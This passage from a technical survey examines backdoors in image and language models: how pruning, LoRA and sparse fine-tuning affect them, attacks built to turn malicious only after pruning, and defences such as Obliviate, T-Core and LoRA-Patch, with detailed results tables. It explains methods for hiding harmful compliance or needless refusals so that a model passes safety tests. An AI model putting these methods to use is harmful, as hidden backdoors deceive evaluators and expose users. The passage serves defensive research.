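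Both groups planted the backdoors by fine-tuning chat models with LoRA on poisoned instructions. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model slant the sentiment of its answer, refuse a harmless request, comply with a harmful one or insert an unwanted line into a program. The ASRs in the table are averages over five attacks, except in the last two rows, which come from a single attack.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Pruning and sparsity | ASR before | ASR after |
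|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Slanted sentiment | Magnitude, 35% | 33.2% | 14.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | Magnitude, 35% | 84.1% | 63.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | Wanda, 50% | 84.1% | 27.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers | Wanda, 50% | 84.2% | 85.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | Slanted sentiment | Magnitude, 35% | 57.2% | 54.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusal | Magnitude, 35% | 90.1% | 66.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Slanted sentiment | Magnitude, 65% | 53.3% | 17.9% |
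| Mistral-7B | Refusal | Magnitude, 65% | 85.3% | 58.1% |
| CodeLlama-7B | Inserted code | Magnitude, 35% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| CodeLlama-13B | Inserted code | Magnitude, 35% | 73.0% | 72.4% |

Two of the starting figures differ from the published ones. Both papers give an average of 92.1% for refusal on Llama-2-7B, but the five results behind it average 84.1%. For harmful answers, the defence results in *BackdoorLLM* start from 96.1%, which would make pruning look mildly useful, but those numbers are identical to the paper's results for a different task, misclassifying sentiment. The paper's own results for harmful answers average 84.2%, and compared with that figure, pruning didn't help.

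Pruning often weakened the backdoors, but seldom enough to make a model safe. Its effect also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. In the refusal test on Llama-2-13B, pruning cut the ASR from 90.9% to 1.0% when the trigger was the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of the request. With the word "BadMagic" at a random position, the ASR rose slightly, from 91.5% to 93.6%. Even with the first trigger, the ASR rose after pruning, from 81.7% to 89.5%, when the planted behaviour was slanted sentiment instead of refusal.

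Many of these backdoors may have survived because they were planted with LoRA, which typically makes small changes to many weights. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, so if LoRA changes a weight from 0.50 to 0.51, pruning will probably keep that weight, including the extra 0.01.

Some of the largest drops came with serious damage to the model. At 65% sparsity, the average conversation score of the Mistral models with refusal backdoors fell from 5.2 to 2.8 out of 10. Wanda raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 7.7 to 11.9 in the Llama-2-7B refusal models. A damaged model may fail to produce the planted refusal for the same reason it fails at other tasks.

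Pruning can also raise the ASR for harmful answers by weakening a model's safety training, since the model may then comply with harmful requests whether or not they contain the trigger. Before pruning, Li and colleagues found that compliance without the trigger averaged 33.3% on Llama-2-7B, but they don't report it after pruning, so we can't tell from the 85.7% how much of the backdoor survived.

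The refusal results on Llama-2-7B don't show that Wanda removes backdoors better than magnitude pruning, because the sparsity differed as well as the method. The two groups apparently used the same backdoored models, since the starting ASRs match for all five attacks. But when both groups applied 4-bit quantization to these models, Min and colleagues got an average ASR of 39.5% and Li and colleagues got 81.5%. Details of the set-up can evidently change the result by about 40 points, which is more than the gap between the two pruning methods. Min and colleagues also write that their pruning used the 100 clean examples from their fine-tuning test. Magnitude pruning needs no data, so extra training may have contributed to their results.

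The evidence on language models is thin. The two papers have two authors in common and use the same kinds of attack, so they aren't fully independent. Each tested only one sparsity per model, so their results don't show how much pruning it takes before a backdoor begins to fail. The Wanda results come from a single 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023, and neither paper tested SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights and so might affect a backdoor differently. In both, the researchers pruned the backdoored model itself, not a version that a user had first fine-tuned for another task.

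## Models built to turn malicious when pruned

The backdoors in the compression experiments already worked before pruning. In a pruning-activated attack, the attacker instead releases a model that turns malicious only when a user prunes it, so the released model can pass a safety test.

### Small weights that cancel large ones

Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.5, −0.2, −0.15 and −0.15, and all four of its inputs are 1. The weighted sum is

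0.5 − 0.2 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0,

so the neuron has no effect. A user who applies 2:4 sparsity by magnitude keeps the two largest weights, 0.5 and −0.2, and sets the others to zero. The sum is now 0.3, and the neuron passes a signal to the next layer. The small weights were hiding what the large ones do, and pruning removed them.

If the inputs equal 1 only when an image contains the attacker's trigger, the pruned model has an ordinary backdoor and behaves normally without the trigger. If ordinary images also make the inputs equal 1, pruning alone brings out the malicious behaviour.

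A backdoor activated by fine-tuning can rely on a similar cancellation, but the attacker has to predict how training on somebody else's data will change the weights. Pruning is easier to predict because the user applies a published rule to weights that the attacker chose.

### Image classifiers that also need a trigger

Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, imagined a hub that scans every upload for backdoors. A developer downloads a model that passed the scan, prunes it to fit on a phone, and checks only that it's still accurate. To exploit this, the attacker prunes a copy of the model at every training step and trains both versions together. If f is the full model and f̂ the pruned copy, the attacker minimises

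L(f(x), y) + L(f(x ⊕ τ), y) + L(f̂(x), y) + L(f̂(x ⊕ τ), y*),

leaving out the constants that weight the four terms. Here y is the correct label, y* the target and x ⊕ τ the image with the trigger. Only the last term favours the target label, and it applies only to the pruned copy.

Tian and colleagues pruned whole filters rather than individual weights, and the models learned during training how to behave differently once pruned. The four-weight example is therefore only an analogy for what happens inside these networks.

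The experiments used a white square as the trigger and pruned 30% of each network. On CIFAR-10, the three unpruned networks classified 91.3% to 93.1% of triggered images correctly, about one percentage point below their accuracy on clean images. After pruning, the average attack success rate was between 89.5% and 96.8%, not counting images that already belonged to the target class. On German traffic signs, it was between 92.8% and 99.4%. Pruning reduced clean accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, which a developer would probably accept in exchange for a smaller model.

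An attacker who doesn't know how much the user will prune can train with several pruned copies at once. Tian and colleagues used one copy pruned by 30%, one by 50% and one by a random amount in between. The attack success rate stayed above 89% throughout that range, except in one network, where it was 65% at 30% pruning. They assumed that the attacker knows which pruning tool the user will choose and that the user doesn't fine-tune.

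In *Silent Until Sparse*, Guo, Brau and colleagues (2026) designed an attack for 2:4 sparsity, a pruning pattern that recent NVIDIA processors can run faster. The attacker chooses which two of every four weights pruning will keep, sets the others to zero, and trains the kept weights so that the model responds to the trigger. The attacker then freezes those weights and trains the others until the full model no longer responds to the trigger, keeping each one too small to displace a frozen weight during pruning. A user who prunes by magnitude therefore gets exactly the network that the attacker trained first.

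NVIDIA's software complicates this because it can reorder the columns of a weight matrix before pruning, so that the large weights are spread more evenly among the groups of four. Suppose a row has these eight weights:

0.5, −0.2, −0.15, −0.15 | 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01

Ordinary 2:4 pruning keeps 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. But if the software first swaps the two weights of −0.15 with 0.1 and 0.05, pruning keeps all four weights from the original first group. They still cancel out, so the backdoor stays inactive.

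This seems to be why the 2021 attack was weaker with reordering when Guo and colleagues tested it on ten networks. Its ASR averaged 99.4% after ordinary 2:4 pruning but 67.9% with reordering, which lowered it to 29.9% in one network. A variant of their own attack keeps every weight meant to be pruned at or below the median size in its row, so reordering can't prevent its removal. The variant's ASR averaged 4.1% before pruning and 99.9% after, with or without reordering.

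The formal guarantee that Guo and colleagues describe is a proof that the user will end up with the attacker's network. Their evidence that the backdoor in that network works comes from measurements, not from the proof. The proof applies only if the user selects weights by magnitude and hasn't changed them beforehand.

Removing suspicious channels before 2:4 pruning didn't prevent the attack. Guo and colleagues applied Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning (CLP), the defence that removes unusually sensitive channels, to the released models and then pruned them to 2:4 sparsity. The attack success rate was still at least 96.9%, and it was at least 99.7% after they trained the pruned models further on clean data.

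The person who prunes a model can also be the attacker. In *RIBAC*, Phan, Shi and colleagues (2022) started from a clean model and planted the backdoor during compression, training the trigger together with the choice of which weights to remove. Even when they left every surviving weight at its original value, the ASR was very high and clean accuracy fell only slightly. As with Poison-then-Hide, the optimised trigger may explain some of this result. Still, a safety test of a well-known model is weak evidence about a pruned copy uploaded by someone else.

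### Language models that need no trigger

Egashira and colleagues built language models that turn malicious only when pruned. The attacker ranks the weights of an ordinary model by their Wanda scores and fine-tunes the highest-ranked half on examples of the malicious behaviour. They then freeze those weights and "repair" the model by training only the lowest-ranked 1% or 5% on examples of good behaviour. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 5% is over 300 million weights. Both steps penalise changes in the model's answers to general instructions, so it remains useful.

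The attacker doesn't know which of vLLM's three pruning methods the user will choose, how much they will prune or what calibration text they will use. But the attacker can estimate how Wanda, one of the three methods, will rank the weights, using the size of each weight and the strength of its input on any ordinary text. The user's text will usually give a similar ranking. Magnitude pruning and SparseGPT also rank weights much as Wanda does, because all three are designed to remove the weights that affect the model least.

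Using so few weights for the repair gives the attacker a wide margin for error. Suppose a layer has 1,000 weights and the user removes the 500 with the lowest scores. A weight that was 30th from the bottom in the attacker's ranking would have to rise more than 470 places to be kept. The repair training raises these weights' scores, but rarely by that much. Pruning removed more than 99% of the repaired weights in 23 of the 35 combinations of model and pruning setting, and at least 91% in the rest.

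The five models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Egashira and colleagues prepared three versions of each, one to comply with harmful requests, one to refuse harmless ones, and one to mention McDonald's. On general benchmarks, every attacked model's average score before pruning was within 4 points of the original's. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR among the five models.

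| Pruning | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | McDonald's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0–9.3% | 0.5–2.1% | 0.1–1.1% |
| Magnitude, 20% | 89.3–95.7% | 92.7–97.0% | 61.5–94.3% |
| Wanda, 20% | 87.3–96.3% | 91.1–95.2% | 27.3–75.5% |
| Wanda, 50% | 80.7–93.0% | 95.5–98.4% | 96.6–99.5% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 63.7–79.7% | 63.2–98.8% | 62.5–96.1% |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 22.0–92.7% | 25.1–78.8% | 1.7–24.9% |
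| SparseGPT, 50% | 36.0–89.3% | 44.6–98.7% | 9.4–62.1% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 19.3–70.7% | 18.7–57.7% | 4.7–34.7% |

The attack worked well with magnitude pruning and with Wanda at 50%, but much less reliably with SparseGPT. For harmful requests, Wanda at 50% raised Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate from 9.3% to 93.0%, while SparseGPT at 50% raised Llama-3.1-8B's only from 2.0% to 36.0%. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to preserve each layer's outputs, which may restore part of the cancellation that pruning would otherwise destroy.

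The McDonald's version was the least consistent. Egashira and colleagues repaired only 1% of the weights for this goal, because repairing a larger share also suppressed the advertising after pruning. They suggest that the model had learned the keyword only superficially. An attacker with this goal therefore has to choose between hiding the advertising well before pruning and making it strong afterwards.

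The attack also worked on larger Qwen models with the same settings, though again less well with SparseGPT. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the ASR for harmful requests was 90.7% after 50% pruning with Wanda and 41.0% with SparseGPT.

Unlike the image attacks, these attacks work without anyone inserting a trigger, so every user of the pruned model is exposed. This also makes some of them easy to notice. A company would quickly see that its chatbot was refusing nine out of ten harmless questions, but it might not discover that the chatbot now complies with harmful requests unless somebody makes one.

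### How much the attack adds

Pruning can make an unattacked language model less safe too. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) tested a pruning method that protects the parts of a model involved in refusing harmful requests. Refusal rates were up to 50% higher than with a comparable method that lacks this protection. Safety training seems to depend on a small part of the network. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several studies in which removing 1% to 5% of a model's neurons, chosen for their role in safety, substantially weakened that training with little effect on general ability. Ordinary pruning may damage some of those neurons by accident.

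The ASR after pruning therefore has to be compared with the ASR of an unattacked model pruned in the same way. The table shows this comparison for harmful requests.

| Model | Pruning | Attacked | Unattacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wanda, 50% | 93.0% | 22.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | SparseGPT, 50% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 2.0% | 7.3% |
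| Llama-3.1-8B | SparseGPT, 50% | 36.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SparseGPT, 2:4 | 19.3% | 18.7% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 6.7% | 43.7% |
| Mistral-7B | SparseGPT, 2:4 | 55.7% | 62.3% |

For Qwen and OLMo, the attack clearly accounts for most of the harm. For Llama with 2:4 SparseGPT, it added almost no harm, and the attacked Mistral model was slightly safer than the unattacked one after the same pruning. The 2:4 results matter less in practice because this pruning ruined even unattacked models. Llama's average benchmark score, for example, fell from 67.3 to 27.2, so few users would use the pruned model without retraining it.

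The repair made Mistral refuse harmful requests much more often than the original did, even before pruning (see the rows without pruning), so someone who compared the two on a safety test would probably choose the attacked version.

### Attempts to keep the attack inactive

Egashira and colleagues tested two defences against the version that complies with harmful requests. In one, the user replaces the ordinary calibration text with harmful requests followed by refusals. In the other, the user prunes half the weights and then puts back 5%. These are either the weights the attacker repaired or the user's best guess at them, which is the weights with the lowest scores in the downloaded model.

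| Model and method, 50% sparsity | No defence | Safety calibration | Repaired weights put back | Guessed weights put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 36.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda | 92.3% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 35.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B, SparseGPT | 89.3% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 54.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Wanda | 80.7% | 86.7% | 5.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 86.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 34.0% |
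| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda | 93.0% | 90.3% | 14.0% | 75.3% |

(The 0.1% is probably a misprint, since a single success among the 300 test requests would be 0.3%.)

Safety calibration nearly eliminated the behaviour with SparseGPT but had no consistent effect with Wanda. This difference is consistent with how the two methods use the calibration data. Wanda uses it only to decide which weights to remove, and the repaired weights still rank low enough to be removed. SparseGPT also uses it to adjust the remaining weights, so refusals in the data can help preserve the model's tendency to refuse. Safety calibration lowered scores on general benchmarks by an average of 3.6 points compared with ordinary calibration text.

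This test favoured the defence because the calibration examples came from the same dataset the attacker had used for the repair. The user also has to guess what the attacker planted. Examples of refusals would hardly help against hidden advertising, and might make a model that already refuses too much refuse even more.

Switching to a different ordinary calibration dataset gives some protection with SparseGPT, but not enough to rely on. When Egashira and colleagues calibrated Qwen on Open Platypus, a collection of reasoning tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) for harmful requests at 50% sparsity fell from 86.7% to 55.0%. With Wanda, it stayed above 90%.

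Putting back the exact weights that the attacker repaired worked well, which is good evidence that those weights were hiding the malicious behaviour. But an ordinary user can't identify them. The repair raised their scores, so many are no longer among the lowest 5%, though nearly all are still in the half that pruning removes. Guessing which weights to put back reduced the ASR in every case, but the result was low only for Llama pruned with SparseGPT.

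A user who had the original model could compute the ranking as it was before the attack. But if the attacker altered a well-known public model, that user could prune the original instead. A model that the attacker trained from scratch may have no clean version to compare it with.

Quantization after pruning made little difference. Egashira and colleagues converted the 2:4-pruned Qwen models to 8-bit or 4-bit weights, and the ASR was between 85% and 128% of its previous value. For harmful requests after pruning with SparseGPT, 4-bit quantization raised the ASR from 50.7% to 64.7%. Fine-tuning the pruned model can lower the ASR more if the user trains on the right data.

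### Testing the model that will run

The more dependable response is to test the model after pruning. Tian and colleagues ran two detectors on their full and pruned models. Neural Cleanse searches for small triggers, and Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) uses classifiers trained on thousands of clean and backdoored models to tell the two kinds apart. The table gives each detector's CIFAR-10 AUC, the probability that it scores a random attacked model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give 0.5.

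| Network | Attacker knew the pruning rate | Neural Cleanse, full | Neural Cleanse, pruned | MNTD, full | MNTD, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Yes | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| MobileNet | Yes | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| VGG-16 | No | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-18 | No | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| MobileNet | No | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

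Both detectors, MNTD and Neural Cleanse, usually did much better on the pruned models. But when the attacker had prepared VGG-16 for a range of pruning rates, MNTD did only a little better than guessing and Neural Cleanse did worse. Tian and colleagues conclude that tests after compression detect the backdoor reliably, which overstates the result for VGG-16.

They compare the attack to "time-of-check, time-of-use" flaws in software, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Quantization can also change a model between checking and use. *Quantization Blindspots* notes that researchers evaluate backdoor defences on full-precision models, while many developers deploy quantized ones. With 4-bit weights, how well the defences worked depended on the dataset.

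The right test after pruning depends on the attack. If pruning alone activates the malicious behaviour, a tester can find it with ordinary and harmful requests, without any special detector. If the behaviour also needs a trigger, the pruned model may pass those tests, so the tester has to search for the trigger.

A hub can't test every version that users might create, but it could prune each upload in a few standard ways and test the results. Removing the smallest 20% of weights, for example, needs no calibration data. This pruning triggered the planted behaviour in at least 61.5% of test answers in every model that Egashira and colleagues attacked, including the larger Qwen models. An attacker who knew about this check could try to design a model that misbehaves only after another kind of pruning.

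Fine-tuning a model before pruning it changes the weights and may disrupt the cancellation, which could disable the attack or activate it early. In all three pruning-activated attacks, the researchers pruned the released model without fine-tuning it first, so their results don't show which outcome is more likely. A user who fine-tunes and then prunes would need to test the model after both steps.

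## Fine-tuning only some of the weights

Researchers use "sparse fine-tuning" to mean two procedures that affect a backdoor differently. In masked fine-tuning, the user trains only a chosen subset of the full downloaded model's weights. In sparse retraining, the user first prunes the model, then trains the remaining weights while holding the removed ones at zero.

Let W be the weights before training, Δ the change that training would make, and M a mask of ones and zeros with the same shape. Masked fine-tuning produces

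W_new = W + M ⊙ Δ,

while sparse retraining produces

W_new = M ⊙ (W + Δ).

Suppose two weights are 0.8 and −0.3, their mask values are 1 and 0, and the changes are 0.1 and 0.2. Masked fine-tuning gives 0.9 and −0.3, so the second weight keeps the attacker's value. Sparse retraining gives 0.9 and 0 because it sets the second weight to zero.

### What a mask leaves in place

Masked fine-tuning leaves every weight outside the mask as the attacker released it, provided the user also switches off weight decay for those weights. A backdoor stored in them can stop working only if changes to the other weights alter the signals that reach it or how later layers use its output.

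Including the backdoor's weights in the mask doesn't guarantee removal either. If they belong to a dormant neuron, they barely change during training on clean data, even if they are trainable. A mask built from the weights with the largest gradients on clean data would leave such a neuron out.

The pruning-activated attack on language models gives some evidence about masks, because the attacker hides the planted behaviour by training only a small share of the other weights and freezing the rest. Egashira and colleagues found that training 1% of the weights was generally enough to make the model refuse harmful requests as often as the original did, but they had to train at least 5% to stop a model from refusing harmless questions. They suggest that refusing harmful requests is easier to relearn because the original model had already learned it.

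Training a small set of weights that excludes the malicious ones can therefore suppress the planted behaviour. But the behaviour came back when pruning removed the trained weights, so the frozen weights still contained it. The attacker also trained on examples that directly opposed the behaviour, and an ordinary user wouldn't know which examples to choose.

### Retraining a pruned model

Egashira and colleagues also tested sparse retraining as a defence. They used the Qwen2.5-7B model that had been attacked so that it complies with harmful requests after pruning. They pruned it to 2:4 sparsity and trained the remaining weights. Training on general instructions improved its benchmark scores but didn't remove the malicious behaviour. When half of the training examples were harmful requests followed by refusals, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero within five training steps, and benchmark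 scores improved about as much as with general instructions.

The attacker had planted the behaviour in weights that pruning tends to keep, so most of the malicious weights could change in both runs. The results differed because the general instructions provided little training signal on how to answer harmful requests, while the refusals trained that behaviour directly.

This result covers one model and one planted behaviour, and the refusals came from the same collection that the attacker had used to hide that behaviour. The case is also favourable because the attack has no trigger, so the user can write examples of the situation where the model misbehaves. For a backdoor with a trigger, matching examples would have to contain the trigger. Clean data alone did not remove the triggered backdoor from Guo and colleagues' pruned image classifiers.

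### Why LoRA is different

LoRA also trains few parameters, but its update, the matrix product BA, isn't sparse. Suppose B is a column with the entries 1, 2 and 3, and A is the row (2, −1, 4). These six numbers produce an update with the rows

(2, −1, 4), (4, −2, 8) and (6, −3, 12),

which changes all nine weights of a three-by-three matrix. If the user adds BA into W, it is possible that no weight keeps the attacker's value, even though the user trained under 1% as many numbers as the model has.

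The update is restricted in direction, since every row is a multiple of (2, −1, 4). An input at right angles to that vector, such as (1, 2, 0), produces the same output as before. When A has more rows, fewer inputs keep the same output.

LoRA can even change a weight that full fine-tuning would leave unchanged. Suppose an output has weights 1 and 6 on two inputs, and only the trigger activates the second input. Clean data produce no gradient for the second weight, so full fine-tuning without weight decay leaves it at 6. LoRA starts with B = 0 and random values in A, say 0.5 and 0.1. Training might change B to 2 and the first entry of A to 0.7, while the second entry stays at 0.1 because clean data never activate its input. The update BA is then 1.4 and 0.2, so the trigger's weight becomes 6.2. This slightly strengthens the backdoor in this example, and nothing in the training directs such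 changes toward removing it.

### Full and restricted tuning on the same backdoors

In LoRA, one kind of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the user freezes the model and trains a small addition to it. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) compared parameter-efficient methods with full fine-tuning in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They planted backdoors in the language models BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA. The triggers were the rare word "mn", a fixed sentence about watching a 3D movie, and a particular sentence structure. The researchers then trained each model on clean film reviews, as a user would.

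In one scenario, the attacker planted the backdoor using a different collection of film reviews from the user's, and in the other, the attacker had the user's own dataset. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after the user fine-tuned the model.

| Model and trigger | Similar data, full fine-tuning | Similar data, LoRA | Same data, full fine-tuning | Same data, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
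| BERT, word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 45.8% | 98.4% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 77.3% | 99.2% |
| BERT, structure | 67.9% | 79.3% | 88.0% | 98.4% |
| RoBERTa, word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 44.7% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 27.5% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, structure | 58.5% | 71.1% | 79.2% | 97.9% |
| LLaMA, word | 33.7% | 100% | 36.0% | 100% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
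| LLaMA, structure | 47.2% | 70.9% | 92.3% | 98.6% |

The attack success rate was higher after LoRA than after full fine-tuning in all 18 comparisons. When the attacker had data similar to the user's, it averaged 90% after LoRA and 43% after full fine-tuning. This is good evidence that restricted tuning preserves such backdoors better. But full fine-tuning didn't reliably remove them, especially when the attacker had the user's own data. In that case, the sentence trigger in LLaMA still worked 99.7% of the time.

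Zhao and colleagues also tested two versions of P-tuning, which trains a few extra vectors that act as a prompt. With similar data, the ASR on RoBERTa averaged 90.4% after version 1 and 58.8% after version 2. The researchers attribute the gap to version 2 training more parameters. But version 2 also puts its vectors into every layer rather than only at the input, so their location may matter as much as their number. On BERT with the sentence trigger and the user's own data, however, the ASR was higher after version 2.

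In a more recent comparison, a backdoor was about as effective after LoRA as after full fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues planted their Poison-then-Hide backdoor, which clean fine-tuning activates, in a ResNet-18. The user then trained 291,554 parameters, or 2.54% of the total, with LoRA on photographs of house numbers. The ASR was 54.98%, compared with an average of 54.10% after full fine-tuning, and clean accuracy was 96.21%, compared with 97.37%. A backdoor of this kind therefore doesn't need full fine-tuning to become active. But the LoRA result comes from one run with one configuration, and it has no reported flip rate.

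### Training exactly the part with the backdoor

Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, studied the opposite situation, in which the user trusts the base model but downloads a LoRA adapter from a stranger. They trained adapters on school mathematics problems and planted triggers that made the model comply with harmful requests. The backdoor was entirely in the adapter, so a user who fine-tuned only the adapter would be training the parameters that contained it.

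It hardly helped. The table gives the average ASR over five attacks:

| Base model | No defence | Fine-tuning the adapter | Pruning | LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 72.7% | 75.0% | 40.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 78.6% | 75.8% | 50.1% |

The fine-tuning took less than a minute on Llama-3-8B, so longer training might have had a larger effect. Still, the result supports the earlier point that being able to update the backdoor's weights is not enough to remove it if the training data don't cause those weights to change.

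LoRA-Patch requires no retraining. It averages the model's activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and treats the difference between the two averages as the direction associated with refusal. Backdoored adapters turned this direction further from the base model's than a clean adapter did. The defence therefore adds a correction, based mostly on the base model's direction, to the activations in the last eight layers. This cut the ASR by about a third to a half and lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems by 1.4 to 2.3 points. Like safety data, it can work only if the backdoor involves harmful requests.

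### Defences that keep the base frozen

Zhao and colleagues use the persistence of backdoors under restricted tuning to detect triggers. They train a second copy of the model on the user's data with random labels, again updating only a few parameters. Because the labels are random, the copy has low confidence on ordinary inputs, but the trigger still produces high confidence. The defence rejects any input on which the copy's confidence exceeds 0.7. For LLaMA with LoRA and similar data, this reduced the ASR from 100% to 0% for the word and sentence triggers, and from 70.9% to 29.0% for the sentence-structure trigger.

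The filter worked less well against task-agnostic backdoors. In *Obliviate*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) tested it on RoBERTa with LoRA against the NeuBA attack, and the ASR was still 88.4% to 99.8%. They think the filter fails because these backdoors don't make the model unusually confident.

Obliviate, their own defence, changes how the user trains the added parameters. The user minimises

L_task − λ₁ Σ ‖W_p‖ + λ₂ Σ ‖a_h‖,

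where L_task is the ordinary error on clean data, W_p are the added weights, and a_h are the attention scores that one head assigns to the words of a text. The second term rewards large added weights, so that they have more influence relative to the frozen ones. The third penalises concentrated attention. For example, if a head gives four words the scores 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the norm is about 0.97, but if each gets 0.25, it is 0.5. A model trained this way should rely less on any single word, including a trigger that it has never seen.

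Kim and colleagues tested three attacks on RoBERTa with three classification tasks and three ways of adding parameters. They counted an attack as successful if any of six triggers made the model misclassify a text that a clean model classifies correctly. On average, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 87.4% to 3.8%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.78 points. In the LoRA version, the user trained only 0.47% of the parameters, and the ASR afterwards was between 2.7% and 9.0%.

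A user can set λ₁ and λ₂ without knowing the trigger, by choosing the largest values that lower validation accuracy by at most 2%. The defence also worked fairly well when the attacker prepared for it by enlarging the model's weights and spreading the attention on triggered texts. With LoRA, that attack had an ASR of 66.3% without the defence and 10.6% with it. The defence was less effective against triggers that aren't single words. With LoRA, the ASR was still 34.0% when the trigger was a sentence structure and 22.4% when it was a writing style.

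Obliviate leaves the backdoor in the frozen weights, so a user who trains separate adapters for several tasks has to apply the defence each time. Kim and colleagues found that cleaning the base model once works poorly if the user then freezes it. After RECIPE, the defence that shrinks weights during continued pretraining, POR still had an ASR of 25.1% with LoRA. Stronger cleaning damages the model in ways that full fine-tuning could repair but training only an adapter can't.

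### Building on trusted data and neurons

A user with limited memory may be able to train only the last few layers, and may trust neither the pretrained model nor the training data. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents T-Core, a defence for image classifiers in this situation. Most defences try to find and remove poisoned examples or neurons. T-Core instead looks for a small number it can trust and builds on those, because finding a few clean examples or neurons should be easier than finding every poisoned one.

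Zhang and colleagues' tests of existing detectors show why removal is difficult when the encoder is frozen. In one test, they poisoned 20% of the target class in the user's data and trained only the output layer. A detector that found 71.9% of the poisoned images reduced the ASR only from 92.2% to 76.0%. They explain that poisoned and clean images have similar features when the user trains only the output layer, so detectors that look for outliers work poorly.

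T-Core has four steps:

1. Train a model on all the data and pick a few images from each class whose relation to other images stays stable from layer to layer.
2. Train a model to get those images wrong while it learns the rest, and add the images with the highest error to the trusted set. These are presumably clean images that share features with the first ones, since a poisoned image can still get its label from the trigger.
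3. Use the trusted images to make the encoder unlearn and then recover its ability to classify them, and keep the channels that this process marks as clean.
4. Train the classifier with the trusted images and channels, and gradually add more images as it improves.

The third step resembles Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, but the user doesn't need a separate set of images already known to be clean. The defence takes a relatively long time to run. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user can wait but can't compute gradients for the whole network.

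In tests on five image datasets, against five attacks on encoders and seven on training data, T-Core reportedly outperformed all 14 defences it was compared with. This is encouraging because the tests include cases where both the encoder and the data are poisoned. But T-Core still has to separate clean channels from backdoored ones, which may be impossible if an attacker makes the backdoor share channels with ordinary features.

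### Varying the mask itself

None of these experiments varies the size and location of a user's mask separately while keeping the backdoor fixed. Yao and colleagues came close when they froze different numbers of layers in a model with Latent Backdoor, but freezing fewer layers changes both the size and the location of the mask. Zhou and colleagues kept the user's training the same and moved the backdoor. Egashira and colleagues varied the size of a mask, but always placed it on the lowest-ranked weights and trained on data that opposed the planted behaviour.

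A direct test would fine-tune copies of one backdoored model on the same clean data, updating, for example, 1%, 10% or 50% of the weights. For each percentage, one run would update weights that include the backdoor, one would update weights away from it and one would update weights chosen at random. Attacks that edit a handful of neurons by hand would suit this test because researchers would know where the backdoor is.

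## Testing whether a backdoor is gone or only quiet

Researchers usually judge a defence by the attack success rate (ASR) immediately after applying it. But a model with a low ASR may still respond to the trigger, just too weakly to change its answer.

Suppose a model scores an image's correct class 4 points above the attacker's target class, and the trigger adds 6 points to the target's score. The target then wins by 2. If a defence cuts the trigger's effect from 6 points to 3, the correct class wins by 1. If every image were like this one, the defence would lower the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 0%, although half of the trigger's effect would remain.

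### Three harder tests

A tester can look for a remaining effect by training the defended model further on clean data and measuring the attack success rate again. Many users would do this training anyway, and it may strengthen features that the trigger still uses. In the example, the backdoor returns if training raises the trigger's effect from 3 to 5.

A tester can also fine-tune the model on a few poisoned examples and see how fast the backdoor comes back. Any network can learn a backdoor from enough examples, so the tester has to train a model that never had one the same way and compare the two. The defended model in the example needs just over 1 extra point, while a clean model with the same scores needs more than 4. Sha and colleagues ran this kind of test by retraining a backdoor into a fine-tuned classifier.

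Finally, the tester can alter the trigger slightly and search for a version that works. This also requires a comparison with a clean model, because small, well-chosen changes to an image can fool clean models too.

All three tests require the trigger. Researchers can use them to evaluate a defence on backdoors they planted, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't run them on a downloaded model.

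### Poison-then-Hide after pruning

Jin and colleagues used fine-pruning to measure how further clean training affects Poison-then-Hide, their attack in which clean fine-tuning activates the backdoor. Fine-pruning removes the channels that are least active on clean images and then trains the rest. The model was a ResNet-50, and the user's task was to classify the aerial images in RESISC.

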